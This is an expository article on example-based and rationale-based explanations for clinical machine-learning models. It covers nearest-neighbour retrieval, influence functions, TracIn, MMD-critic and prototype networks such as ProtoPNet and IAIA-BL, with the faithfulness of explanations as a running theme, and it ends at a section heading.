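# Example-based and rationale-based explanations as checks on clinical machine-learning models

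## What are example-based and rationale-based explanations?

Diagnostic decision support software suggests a diagnosis or finding to a clinician, who makes the decision. Much of this software now relies on machine learning, and a learned model by itself outputs only the name of a diagnosis or finding and a number. Programs can show an example-based or rationale-based explanation next to this output, and some show both. An example-based explanation shows past patients who resemble the new one or who are typical of the suggested diagnosis. A rationale-based explanation briefly states the findings or reasoning said to support the prediction.

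In a hypothetical case, a radiologist is reading the chest radiograph of a man on a surgical ward, and the program suggests a right pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) with a score of 0.91. Below the score are three older radiographs from other patients, each labeled "pneumothorax", and a sentence reading, "A lung edge is visible on the right, with no lung markings beyond it." Real systems have similar layouts. The demonstration interface of *MED-COPILOT* (2026), a medical assistant, retrieves the most similar patient from a repository of 36,000 cases, along with evidence from clinical guidelines. The user then chooses whether the assistant uses the similar case, the guidelines or both to answer questions.

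The part of the program that produced the 0.91 is a classifier, a function that takes an image, a signal or a record and returns a score for each possible diagnosis. Developers fitted this function to training cases rather than writing it by hand. Each training case is a past patient's image, signal or record with a label, which is the diagnosis or finding that someone recorded for the case. The label may be wrong. If whoever wrote a report missed a small pneumothorax, the model learned from that mistake just as it learned from correct labels.

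The classifier converts an image x into an embedding g(x), a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the case. It then computes the score h(g(x)) from the embedding. To find similar cases, the program compares g(x) with the embeddings of the training cases and returns the closest ones, a step called retrieval. "Similar" therefore means that the embeddings are close. Two radiographs may have close embeddings because both show a collapsed lung or because both came from the same portable machine, and a reader cannot tell which from the distance alone.

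In this arrangement, the classifier would have returned 0.91 even if nobody had retrieved the three older films. In other designs, the retrieved cases affect the prediction. *MKG-CARE* (Xu and Liu, 2026) describes an image-diagnosis model that retrieves similar cases, estimates how reliable each one is, and weights its contribution to the prediction accordingly. Written reasons vary in the same way. A language model may write out its steps, called a chain of thought, before or with its answer, or a separate component may write a sentence after the prediction is fixed.

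The most widely used explanation in radiology is the heat map, which is neither example-based nor rationale-based. It colours the image regions that a method estimates mattered most for the score, showing where the evidence was but not what it was. A warm patch over the upper right chest could equally mean a lung edge or a tube crossing the same area, whereas the written sentence specifies the lung edge and the older films let a reader look for what they share with the new one.

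### Checking one prediction and auditing many

A clinician at the point of care has little time and wants to know whether the model's prediction is right for one patient. She can look for the lung edge herself, and the retrieved cases may indicate that the model is unreliable for this patient. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes two such signs. If the nearest training cases carry conflicting labels, the model has probably not learned a coherent concept for such patients. If even the nearest case is far away, the patient is unlike anything in the training data. The distance that counts as far differs between hospitals and scanners, so each site has to calibrate its own threshold.

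An audit is a systematic review of many predictions to find errors and their causes. The audit team wants to know what the model relies on and has no decision to make about the man on the ward. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which some pneumothorax classifiers rely on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Such a model does well on patients already diagnosed and treated, but may fail on untreated patients, who need it most.

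A radiologist who notices a drain in one or two of the three older films has learned very little, since many patients with a pneumothorax have drains. An audit team that retrieves the same kind of examples, the nearest neighbours, for 500 positive predictions has enough films to see a pattern. If nearly all of those films contain drains, and the model also flags patients who have a drain but a fully expanded lung, the team has strong reason to investigate whether the model is relying on drains.

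Reviews of the field make a related distinction between local explanations, which concern a single prediction, and global ones, which describe a model's behaviour across a population. This distinction matches the two uses only loosely, because an audit can combine hundreds of local explanations. Physicians may also be involved in both uses. Aktas and colleagues describe them as users of a tool, as evaluators of tools that a hospital might adopt, and as a source of feedback when a model relies on something anatomically absurd.

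### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the man on the ward already has a chest drain, and the drain accounts for nearly all of the model's score of 0.91. He also has a pneumothorax, and the lung edge is clearly visible. The diagnosis is then correct, and the sentence on the screen is medically sound and true of the image, but it is false as an explanation of the model's score. The next patient with the same lung edge and no drain may get a score of 0.2.

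Researchers describe this gap with the terms plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Earlier authors often conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took both terms from previous work and argued for keeping them separate. The lung-edge sentence is plausible but unfaithful. "The score is high because of a tube at the right chest wall" would be a faithful but implausible explanation, which a radiologist would dislike but an audit team would very much want. Aktas and colleagues consider plausible, unfaithful explanations more worrying because a reader cannot tell them from faithful ones by looking at them.

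Written rationales are especially likely to be plausible without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to produce sentences like those a person would write, so its output tends to be plausible, but nothing in the training ties that output to the classifier. Asking physicians whether a rationale seems right therefore measures only its plausibility. Faithfulness needs other tests, such as changing the input and checking whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies.

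An explanation can also improve people's decisions without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Such a signal might still be useful to a clinician, but it would mislead an auditor who took it for a report of the model's reasoning.

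Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness and easier to measure. It is the share of cases in which a simplified explanation, such as a short list of rules, reproduces the model's output. Treating high fidelity as proof of faithfulness assumes that two models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way. The pneumothorax example shows how that assumption can fail, because a rule about lung edges and a rule about drains agree on every patient who has both.

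Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the model. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended purpose.

### From MYCIN's rules to learned models

Medical programs gave reasons for their advice well before neural networks came into clinical use. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics using if-then rules drawn from experts. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues show how it explained its reasoning. In their sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program then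 prints the rule it is trying to apply. The organism is already known to be a gram-negative, facultative rod, so if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The physician can then type HOW to learn where any of these facts came from. For the gram stain, the answer is "You said so", with the number of the earlier question.

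MYCIN could do this because it recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, and composed its answers from that record. This design almost guaranteed that its explanations were what researchers later called faithful, since it displayed the rule it was actually using.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a consultation program, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked next to last, at −0.45. The sample was narrow, because 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors. The survey also recorded what physicians thought they wanted, which may differ from what would help them catch a mistake. Teach and Shortliffe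 recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Persuasiveness is plausibility, and they did not list faithfulness as a separate requirement, perhaps because a program that printed its own rules gave little reason to worry about it.

MYCIN's explanations had a different weakness, which emerged when William Clancey tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. The explanations were of surprisingly little use to a learner. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, Clancey attributes this to what the rules left out. MYCIN could report that it had used a rule but could not explain why the rule was true. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight, but MYCIN did not contain the reason, which is that the drug binds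 in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Under another rule, *E. coli* and two similar organisms became likelier causes of bacterial meningitis if the patient was taking corticosteroids. MYCIN also lacked the reason for this rule, which is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

Clancey also found that physicians who believed and followed a rule very often could not say why it was correct. Even a reason that satisfies people may be wrong. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biological research discredited that explanation, though it remained a good way to remember a valid sign. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) held that people can construct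 any number of rationalizations for or against a rule. He no longer saw a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, and thought it more useful as a record of why the designers changed their model.

A trained neural network contains many numerical weights rather than rules, and printing the weights explains nothing to a physician. *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (1999), by Caruana and colleagues, proposed showing similar cases instead. The method passes a new patient through the trained network, records the activations of its hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output), and finds the training patients who produce the most similar activations. For a decision tree the step is simpler, because patients who end up in the same leaf are already a group of similar cases. Retrieval by embedding, as on the invented screen, applies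 the same idea to larger networks.

Cases chosen this way don't show in what respect they are similar. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) presents a model that provides this information itself. It sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster by a prototype, which is a real case that represents the group, and a list of the features that matter for membership. In a collection of recipes, it found a chili cluster, chose "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype, and marked beer, chili powder and tomato as the defining ingredients.

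The model combines the prototype and the feature list by weighting the possible values of each feature. Every value starts with a weight of λ. If the feature is on the cluster's list, the prototype's value gets a weight of λ(1 + c) instead. With λ = 1 and c = 50, settings from one of the paper's illustrations, a listed feature with three possible values gives the prototype's value a weight of 51 and the others a weight of 1 each. Members of the cluster then share the prototype's value about 96% of the time on average. The prototype has no influence on features off the list. The model infers the clusters, prototypes and lists jointly, so each prototype comes with a list of the features that make it typical of its cluster.

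Kim and colleagues asked 24 people to assign recipes to clusters using only the ingredients. Participants were right 85.9% of the time when the clusters were described by prototypes, compared with 71.3% when they were described by lists of top ingredients from a standard topic model. Participants did not prefer the prototypes, and seem not to have noticed that they did better with them. The result is some evidence that examples can convey what a group has in common. It is weaker evidence for pairing cases with reasons, because the experimenters did not show participants the marked features. Participants also did not have to decide whether a model's prediction was wrong, as clinicians must.

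Today's language models can supply the medical content that MYCIN's printouts lacked. They write a fluent reason next to the diagnosis, including anatomy and mechanism, but without MYCIN's guarantee that the stated reason is the one the program used. Aktas and colleagues advise judging such text separately for clinical usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the patient's data and faithfulness. Experiments with clinicians have mostly tested other kinds of explanation. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 31 studies that tested explanations in clinical decision support with their users. More than 80% of them used methods that assign importance to input features or image regions after the fact, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians.

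## How does a system choose the training cases it shows?

A program may show a training case because it resembles the new patient, because training on it changed the prediction for that patient, or because it is typical of the training data. These criteria often pick different cases from the same data. If the screen just labels them all "related cases", the reader can't tell what they are evidence of.

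### Retrieving the nearest cases

The three older radiographs in the pneumothorax example came from nearest-neighbour retrieval. This rule answers the question of which past patients the model represents most like the new one. The program returns the k training cases with the closest embeddings, where k is a number that the developers choose. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b,

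cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96.

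The similarity score for two patients depends on the embedding and formula used to calculate it, and a score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that they have the same disease. Cohen, McCall-Junkin and Brunson (2024), in *Clinical prediction with localized modeling using similarity-based cohorts*, found that researchers have proposed many measures of patient similarity, disagree about which to use and rarely compare them systematically. Any of these measures may also differ from what a clinician means by "similar".

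### What a same-label display leaves out

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a mole and predicts melanoma, a skin cancer, with a score of 0.80. The five nearest training cases are a melanoma (similarity 0.93), an ordinary benign mole called a nevus (0.91), another nevus (0.90), a second melanoma (0.88) and a third nevus (0.86).

Some displays show only neighbours with the predicted label. In this example, the clinician would see the two melanomas, at 0.93 and 0.88, but not the three nevi. If the layout has room for five pictures, the program might fetch three more melanomas from further down the ranking, and the clinician would then see five melanomas.

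If the model had predicted "nevus" for the same photograph, the display would have shown three nevi, at 0.91, 0.90 and 0.86. The labels on a filtered display do not indicate whether the prediction is right, because the filter selects only cases whose labels match it. The filter also removes the warning sign that Innani and colleagues describe, a set of nearest cases with conflicting labels.

The three nevi don't show that the model is wrong, either. If the archive contains 20 nevi for every melanoma, five cases drawn at random would rarely include any melanomas, so two out of five is a high proportion. A dermatologist who saw the full list might still reasonably want a biopsy. She would also know that the model places this mole in a region where benign and malignant cases mix, which the filtered display hides. A display could show this with all five neighbours, or with the nearest case of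 each diagnosis side by side. Here those would be a melanoma at 0.93 and a nevus at 0.91, which are nearly equal.

### Retrieval beside a finished model

Even the full list may have little to do with how the model reached its score. In many systems, developers add retrieval to a classifier they have already trained, which Innani and colleagues call post hoc. The search and the classifier use the same embedding in different ways.

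Two photographs can have embeddings with a cosine similarity of 1 and still be classified differently. For example, a classifier might add the two numbers in an embedding and predict melanoma if the total is above 5. The embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 6) point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, but their totals are 3 and 9, so the classifier calls the first mole benign and the second malignant. Two photographs can also be far apart for reasons that don't affect the diagnosis, because the final step of a classifier may give almost no weight to the entries that record lighting or skin tone, while the cosine formula counts those entries like any others. Similarity is even less closely tied to the classifier's prediction if the program searches with an embedding from a different network, as it may have to when a vendor does not give access to the classifier's internal values.

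Developers can test the connection between the retrieved cases and the classifier's prediction with a nearest-neighbour surrogate, a second, simpler model that predicts by a vote among those cases. The cases on the screen fully determine the surrogate's answer, so they are a faithful explanation of the surrogate. To check how well the surrogate stands in for the classifier, developers measure its fidelity, which is the share of patients for whom the two models give the same answer. If they agree on 930 of 1,000 new patients, fidelity is 93%, and the program can flag the other 70 instead of presenting their neighbours as an explanation. For the mole, the cases vote three to two for nevus, which differs from the classifier's prediction, so the clinician learns that these five cases do not account for that prediction.

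Developers can raise fidelity by choosing, for each patient, the k that brings the vote closest to the classifier's score, but this can hide contrary cases. For the mole, the vote for melanoma is 100% with one neighbour, 50% with two, 33% with three, 50% with four and 40% with five. The 100% from a single neighbour is closest to the classifier's 0.80, so the program would display one melanoma and no nevi. The surrogate then agrees more closely with the classifier only because it has dropped the same contrary cases that the label filter removed. A surrogate with a variable k should therefore show the chosen k and the votes for the other values tried.

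A system can also predict directly from the neighbours, without a separate classifier. Cohen and colleagues reviewed a clinical version of this approach, in which a program retrieves a group of similar patients and fits a small statistical model to that group alone. The review covered 27 studies published between 1997 and 2022, most commonly on prognosis and diagnosis. A physician can inspect both the group and the small model. The reviewers concluded that the approach has potential but still needs rigorous comparison with competing methods, so it is not yet clear how much accuracy, if any, a hospital would give up for that transparency.

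### Finding cases that changed the prediction

Influence methods estimate how the prediction for a patient would differ if the model had never seen a particular training case. The direct way to find out is to delete the case, retrain the model and compare the two predictions. Doing this for each of 50,000 training cases would take 50,000 training runs.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Instead of deleting a training case z, the method estimates what would happen if z counted very slightly more in training. Its effect on a new case t is

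I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's trained weights, and the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model fits case z and its label. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast that loss changes as each weight increases, which determines how training on z shifts the weights. The gradient ∇L(t, θ) does the same for the new patient. (The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works.) H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it records how steeply that average rises when the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives z more effect in directions where the average loss rises slowly and less where it rises steeply.

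If I is positive, giving z more weight would increase the loss on the new patient. Removing z from the n training cases amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in the loss is −I/n.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which is the length of hospital stay it predicts for everyone, and its loss is half the squared error. Four training patients stayed 2, 2, 2 and 6 days, so training sets the prediction to the average, 3. A new patient stayed 2 days. The gradient is the prediction minus the true stay, which is 1 for the new patient and −3 for the patient who stayed 6 days, and H is 1. The influence of the 6-day patient is therefore −(1 × 1 × −3), or 3, and the formula predicts that removing that patient would change the new patient's loss by −3/4. Retraining without that patient gives an average of 2 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0, a change of −0.5. The estimate has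 the right sign but is too large, which is unsurprising because the removed patient was a quarter of the training data.

At the bedside, nobody knows the new patient's true diagnosis, so the program has to compute the loss for the predicted label. The score then measures how much a training case supports the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also uses the predicted label but reverses the sign, so removing a case with a positive score is expected to lower the model's confidence. Both sign conventions are in use, so a display of "positive" cases needs a note on which one it follows.

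Influential training cases need not resemble the new case. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish by retraining only the last layer of an image network. For one correctly classified fish, some of the most helpful training images were dogs, even though the model represented them very differently from the fish. A same-label filter would discard these dogs, and a nearest-neighbour search would probably miss them. Training images that share the new image's label can also be harmful. In a task with handwritten digits, one picture of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7. Such cases may confuse a clinician assessing one patient, but an audit team could learn a good deal from them about how the training data shaped the model.

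In a medical example, Koh and Liang used records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under 10, of whom 3 had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 children had returned, and the retrained model wrongly classified many children in the test data. The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. The influence scores did reveal it, because for a randomly chosen child that the model got wrong, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. However, Koh and Liang had created the fault themselves, and the model was a logistic regression, a simple type for which the formula's assumptions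 hold.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by following the training process. A network learns in many small steps, each of which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few training cases. In its ideal form, TracIn scores a training case z by adding up how much each step that used z reduced the loss on the new case t. If each step uses one case, the scores of all the training cases sum to the total reduction in loss on t over training.

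Recording every step is impractical, so the usable version relies on checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers save at intervals:

TracIn(z, t) ≈ Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, wᵢ) · ∇L(t, wᵢ)

The sum runs over the checkpoints, where wᵢ is the weights saved at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the training step size at that stage. The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, which means that a step that improved the fit to z also improved the fit to t. Garima and colleagues call cases with positive totals proponents and those with negative totals opponents.

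Influence functions and TracIn differ sharply when the archive contains near copies. Suppose it includes six photographs of the same melanoma. Deleting one would hardly change the model because five remain, so an influence function should score each photograph close to zero. TracIn scores each photograph based on the training steps that used it, so all six may rank high.

TracIn's weak point is the choice of checkpoints. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. In experiments by Garima and colleagues, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. This is a problem for a hospital that has only the final version of a model.

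### How stable are influence estimates?

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. A deep network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) deleted influential training cases one at a time, retrained the network, and compared the real changes with the estimated ones. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For networks trained on handwritten digits with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the correlation was 0.87 for a small network of 2,600 weights and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. Without the penalty, the small network's correlation was 0.35.

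The result also depended on the test image. For one small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, so a good average would not guarantee a good explanation for a particular patient. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15 for both images tested. The method of measurement may partly explain these low correlations. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all the data, the loss on one of the two images changed by 0.679, which could mask the effect of deleting a single photograph.

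Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence estimates are fairly accurate for a different quantity, which they defined and called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF describes how the trained network would change if it were adjusted to fit a chosen case less well, with penalties for any change in its predictions on the training data and any large movement of its weights. The table gives the Spearman correlations between influence estimates and three measured effects of removing a digit image.

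| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each network had only 20 deletions, so the individual figures are rough, but the gap between the first and last columns is too wide for the small sample to explain. Bae and colleagues consider the PBRF good enough for many purposes, including finding wrong labels. The PBRF does not support a claim such as "without this patient, the model would have predicted nevus", which is how most readers would understand an influential case. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reached the compatible conclusion that the estimates predict the effect of a limited amount of further training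 and become less accurate as that training continues.

Influence functions work much better for simpler models. Bae and colleagues found that they closely matched retraining for logistic regressions on a cancer dataset and a diabetes dataset. Many clinical risk scores are models of this kind. Developers can also train only the last layer of a deep network, freezing the rest, as Koh and Liang did with the dogs and fish. This is equivalent to fitting a logistic regression to the embeddings, so the estimates should be sound for that layer, but they do not cover the cases that shaped the embeddings.

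### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The main advance is *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which calculates exactly how a prediction depends on the weight of each training case by differentiating back through the entire training run. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random 1% portions of the training data and retraining. For an image network, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods on the same test. For a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The effect of removing 1% of the data is easier to detect than the effect of removing one case, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of Basu and colleagues.

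Ilyas and Engstrom achieve part of the gain by fixing all the randomness in training and asking how this specific model would have turned out with different data. If the randomness is not fixed, training the same network twice on the same data produces two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the cases vary, and no method can attribute those differences to the data. Their question suits an audit of a deployed model, but answering it requires the complete training procedure, which a hospital that bought the model is unlikely to have. The procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in a case's weight have orderly effects. Many standard procedures are not smooth, although developers can often construct a smooth version.

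The computation MAGIC requires is another obstacle. Each prediction needs its own pass back through training, which takes about as much computation as training the model, so an audit of 500 predictions would need 500 passes. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes by measuring well-chosen mixtures of many predictions in each one and estimating the individual influences from the mixtures. With the same number of passes, their two algorithms, MAGE and SPELL, outperformed the available alternatives on a small image network and a small language model.

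Even an accurate score identifies only the case, and the reader still has to work out what in the case mattered. To examine this in language models, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed every training sentence with a given property, such as a grammatical construction, and retrained to confirm that the model had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether three approximate influence methods ranked the same sentences highest. For one construction, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property. The figure was at most 35% for facts linking two names, such as a capital and its country, and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", although a simple word-matching search found the reflexives every time.

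Most of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the target in some way. With one method, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia mentioned just one of the two names. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each one only once, so the percentages might change with another run. The same difficulty would arise with the mole, because if a top-ranked melanoma photograph also contained a ruler, you couldn't tell from its high score whether the lesion or the ruler affected the model.

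None of these tests of deep networks used clinical images. A developer who wants to show influential cases to clinicians would have to repeat the retraining check on the medical model.

### Finding cases that summarise the data

Representative selection starts from the whole collection of cases rather than from a new patient. It looks for a few cases that together represent the collection fairly, and for cases that those few represent poorly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced a method called MMD-critic that selects the first group, called prototypes, and then the second, called criticisms.

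MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far two collections differ. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that is high when two cases are alike and low when they are not. The squared discrepancy between the full data and a set of prototypes is

MMD² = (average k between data cases) − 2 × (average k between data cases and prototypes) + (average k between prototypes)

The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many data cases, and the last term penalises prototypes that duplicate one another. The program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the case that lowers the total most. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes how it then finds the criticisms. The program computes each case's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes, and selects the cases with the highest values. These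 cases come from parts of the data that the prototypes underrepresent.

Suppose that 90% of the photographs in an archive show brown lesions and 10% show pink ones, and that the kernel is 1 for two lesions of the same colour and 0 otherwise. The average similarity between photographs in the archive is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. A single brown prototype gives a squared discrepancy of 0.82 − 1.8 + 1, or 0.02, and a pink one gives 0.82 − 0.2 + 1, or 1.62, so the program picks a brown lesion. The criticism value is then 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, for brown lesions and 0.1 − 0, or 0.1, for pink ones, so the criticisms are pink. This could matter clinically because some melanomas contain little pigment and look pink, and a clinician shown only the brown prototype would not learn that the archive contained such lesions.

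*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) classes MMD-critic as a method that comes before the model, because it analyses only the dataset. Its prototypes can show what was available to learn from, but the classifier may have learned something else. To check the classifier itself, an audit team can run it on the prototypes and criticisms and compare its errors on the two groups. The survey also describes ProtoDash, a variant that weights each prototype by importance, so that a reader can distinguish a prototype that represents thousands of patients from one that represents a handful.

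Some evidence suggests that people benefit from seeing the awkward cases. *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on selecting images for experts to label, describes a pilot study of MMD-critic in which participants sorted new items into classes most accurately when they had seen both prototypes and criticisms. As in the recipe experiment, participants did not have to catch a model's mistakes.

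## Do prototype models decide by the cases they show?

A prototype network computes its score by comparing the new case with stored examples, and the program can display those same examples as the explanation. When developers instead add retrieval to a finished classifier, the retrieved cases don't affect the score. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced a prototype network called ProtoPNet and tested it on photographs of birds and cars. Several later medical models use adapted versions of its design.

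### From an image to two class scores

ProtoPNet's convolutional layers turn an image into a grid of embeddings, one for each region. A bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 7 by 7 grid, and each of the 49 embeddings contains 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of numbers with the same length as one embedding. Each bird species has ten prototypes, so one can stand for the head and another for the wing.

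For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance d to all 49 embeddings, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. It then converts each distance into a similarity score:

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The constant ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when d is 0. The score is high when an embedding is close to the prototype and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly the prototype's pattern appears anywhere in the image. It multiplies this score by a separate weight for each class, then adds the results across all prototypes to get each class's score. The weights start at 1 for the prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class.

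Suppose a network with two prototypes per class analyses the mole from the earlier example, using natural logarithms and an ε of 0.0001.

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma: ragged border | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Melanoma: blue-grey area | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Nevus: even brown network | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Nevus: smooth border | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The similarities add up to 4.14 for the melanoma prototypes and 3.21 for the nevus prototypes. The melanoma score is therefore 4.14 − 0.5 × 3.21, or 2.54, and the nevus score is 3.21 − 0.5 × 4.14, or 1.14. The softmax function, which converts class scores into probabilities, gives melanoma a probability of 0.80. A clinician could check this arithmetic by hand and see that the mole's resemblance to the brown network of a nevus lowered the melanoma score by 1.20.

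In the first of three training stages, developers adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The training objective rewards correct predictions. It also pulls some part of each image towards a prototype of that image's class and pushes every part away from the prototypes of other classes. At this stage, a prototype is only a list of numbers with no corresponding picture.

The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the closest embedding of a patch from a training image of the same class. The prototype then corresponds exactly to part of a real training case, which supplies its picture. Chen, Li and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection cannot change a correct prediction made with enough confidence if it moves the prototypes only slightly. Developers then refit the final weights with a penalty that pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero,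 so that the model relies less on evidence against other classes. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same networks without prototypes, and for two of the six networks it was higher.

### Prototypes for mammograms and EEGs

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapts ProtoPNet to breast masses on mammograms. The model scores a mass's margin by comparing it with prototypes of three kinds: circumscribed (a clear edge), indistinct (a fuzzy edge) and spiculated (spikes radiating outwards, a typical sign of cancer). It predicts malignancy from these scores, so a radiologist can disagree with the model's assessment of the margin as well as with its prediction.

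The first model tried was an unchanged ProtoPNet. Its accuracy on validation images was high, but it based its predictions on parts of the image that were medically irrelevant to the margin.

To correct this, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 of the 1,136 images. Training penalized the model whenever a prototype responded outside the marked area, or anywhere in an image of a different class. Barnett and colleagues also replaced the highest similarity with an average of the highest few. The finished model classified margins as accurately as a conventional network trained on the same data.

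ProtoPMed-EEG applies the approach to electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, trained it to distinguish seizures, four seizure-like patterns and everything else. Eight medical professionals classified EEGs more accurately with its help. A preprint of the study, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), describes the full architecture.

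This model compares whole 50-second recordings rather than parts of them, and represents each recording as an embedding of 1,275 numbers. Its similarity score is 64 times the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so the maximum is 64.

The model has 45 prototypes. Thirty each represent a single class, five for each of the six classes, and the other 15 each represent a recording that lies between two classes. A prototype between "seizure" and "generalized periodic discharges", for example, raises the scores of both classes and lowers those of the other four. This fits the suspicion of many neurologists that the patterns form a continuum. The developers also tried a training term that forces classes apart, but the results were much worse. They suspect that the term penalised the model for correctly placing ambiguous recordings between classes.

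Doubtful labels are another problem, since two raters agreed on only 52% of recordings on average. The developers therefore limited projection to 10,641 recordings with at least 20 expert votes. Clinicians can see how the experts' votes were split for each prototype, which makes its label easier to judge than in an ordinary display of similar cases, although a different group of experts might have voted differently.

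### Does the explanation match the computation?

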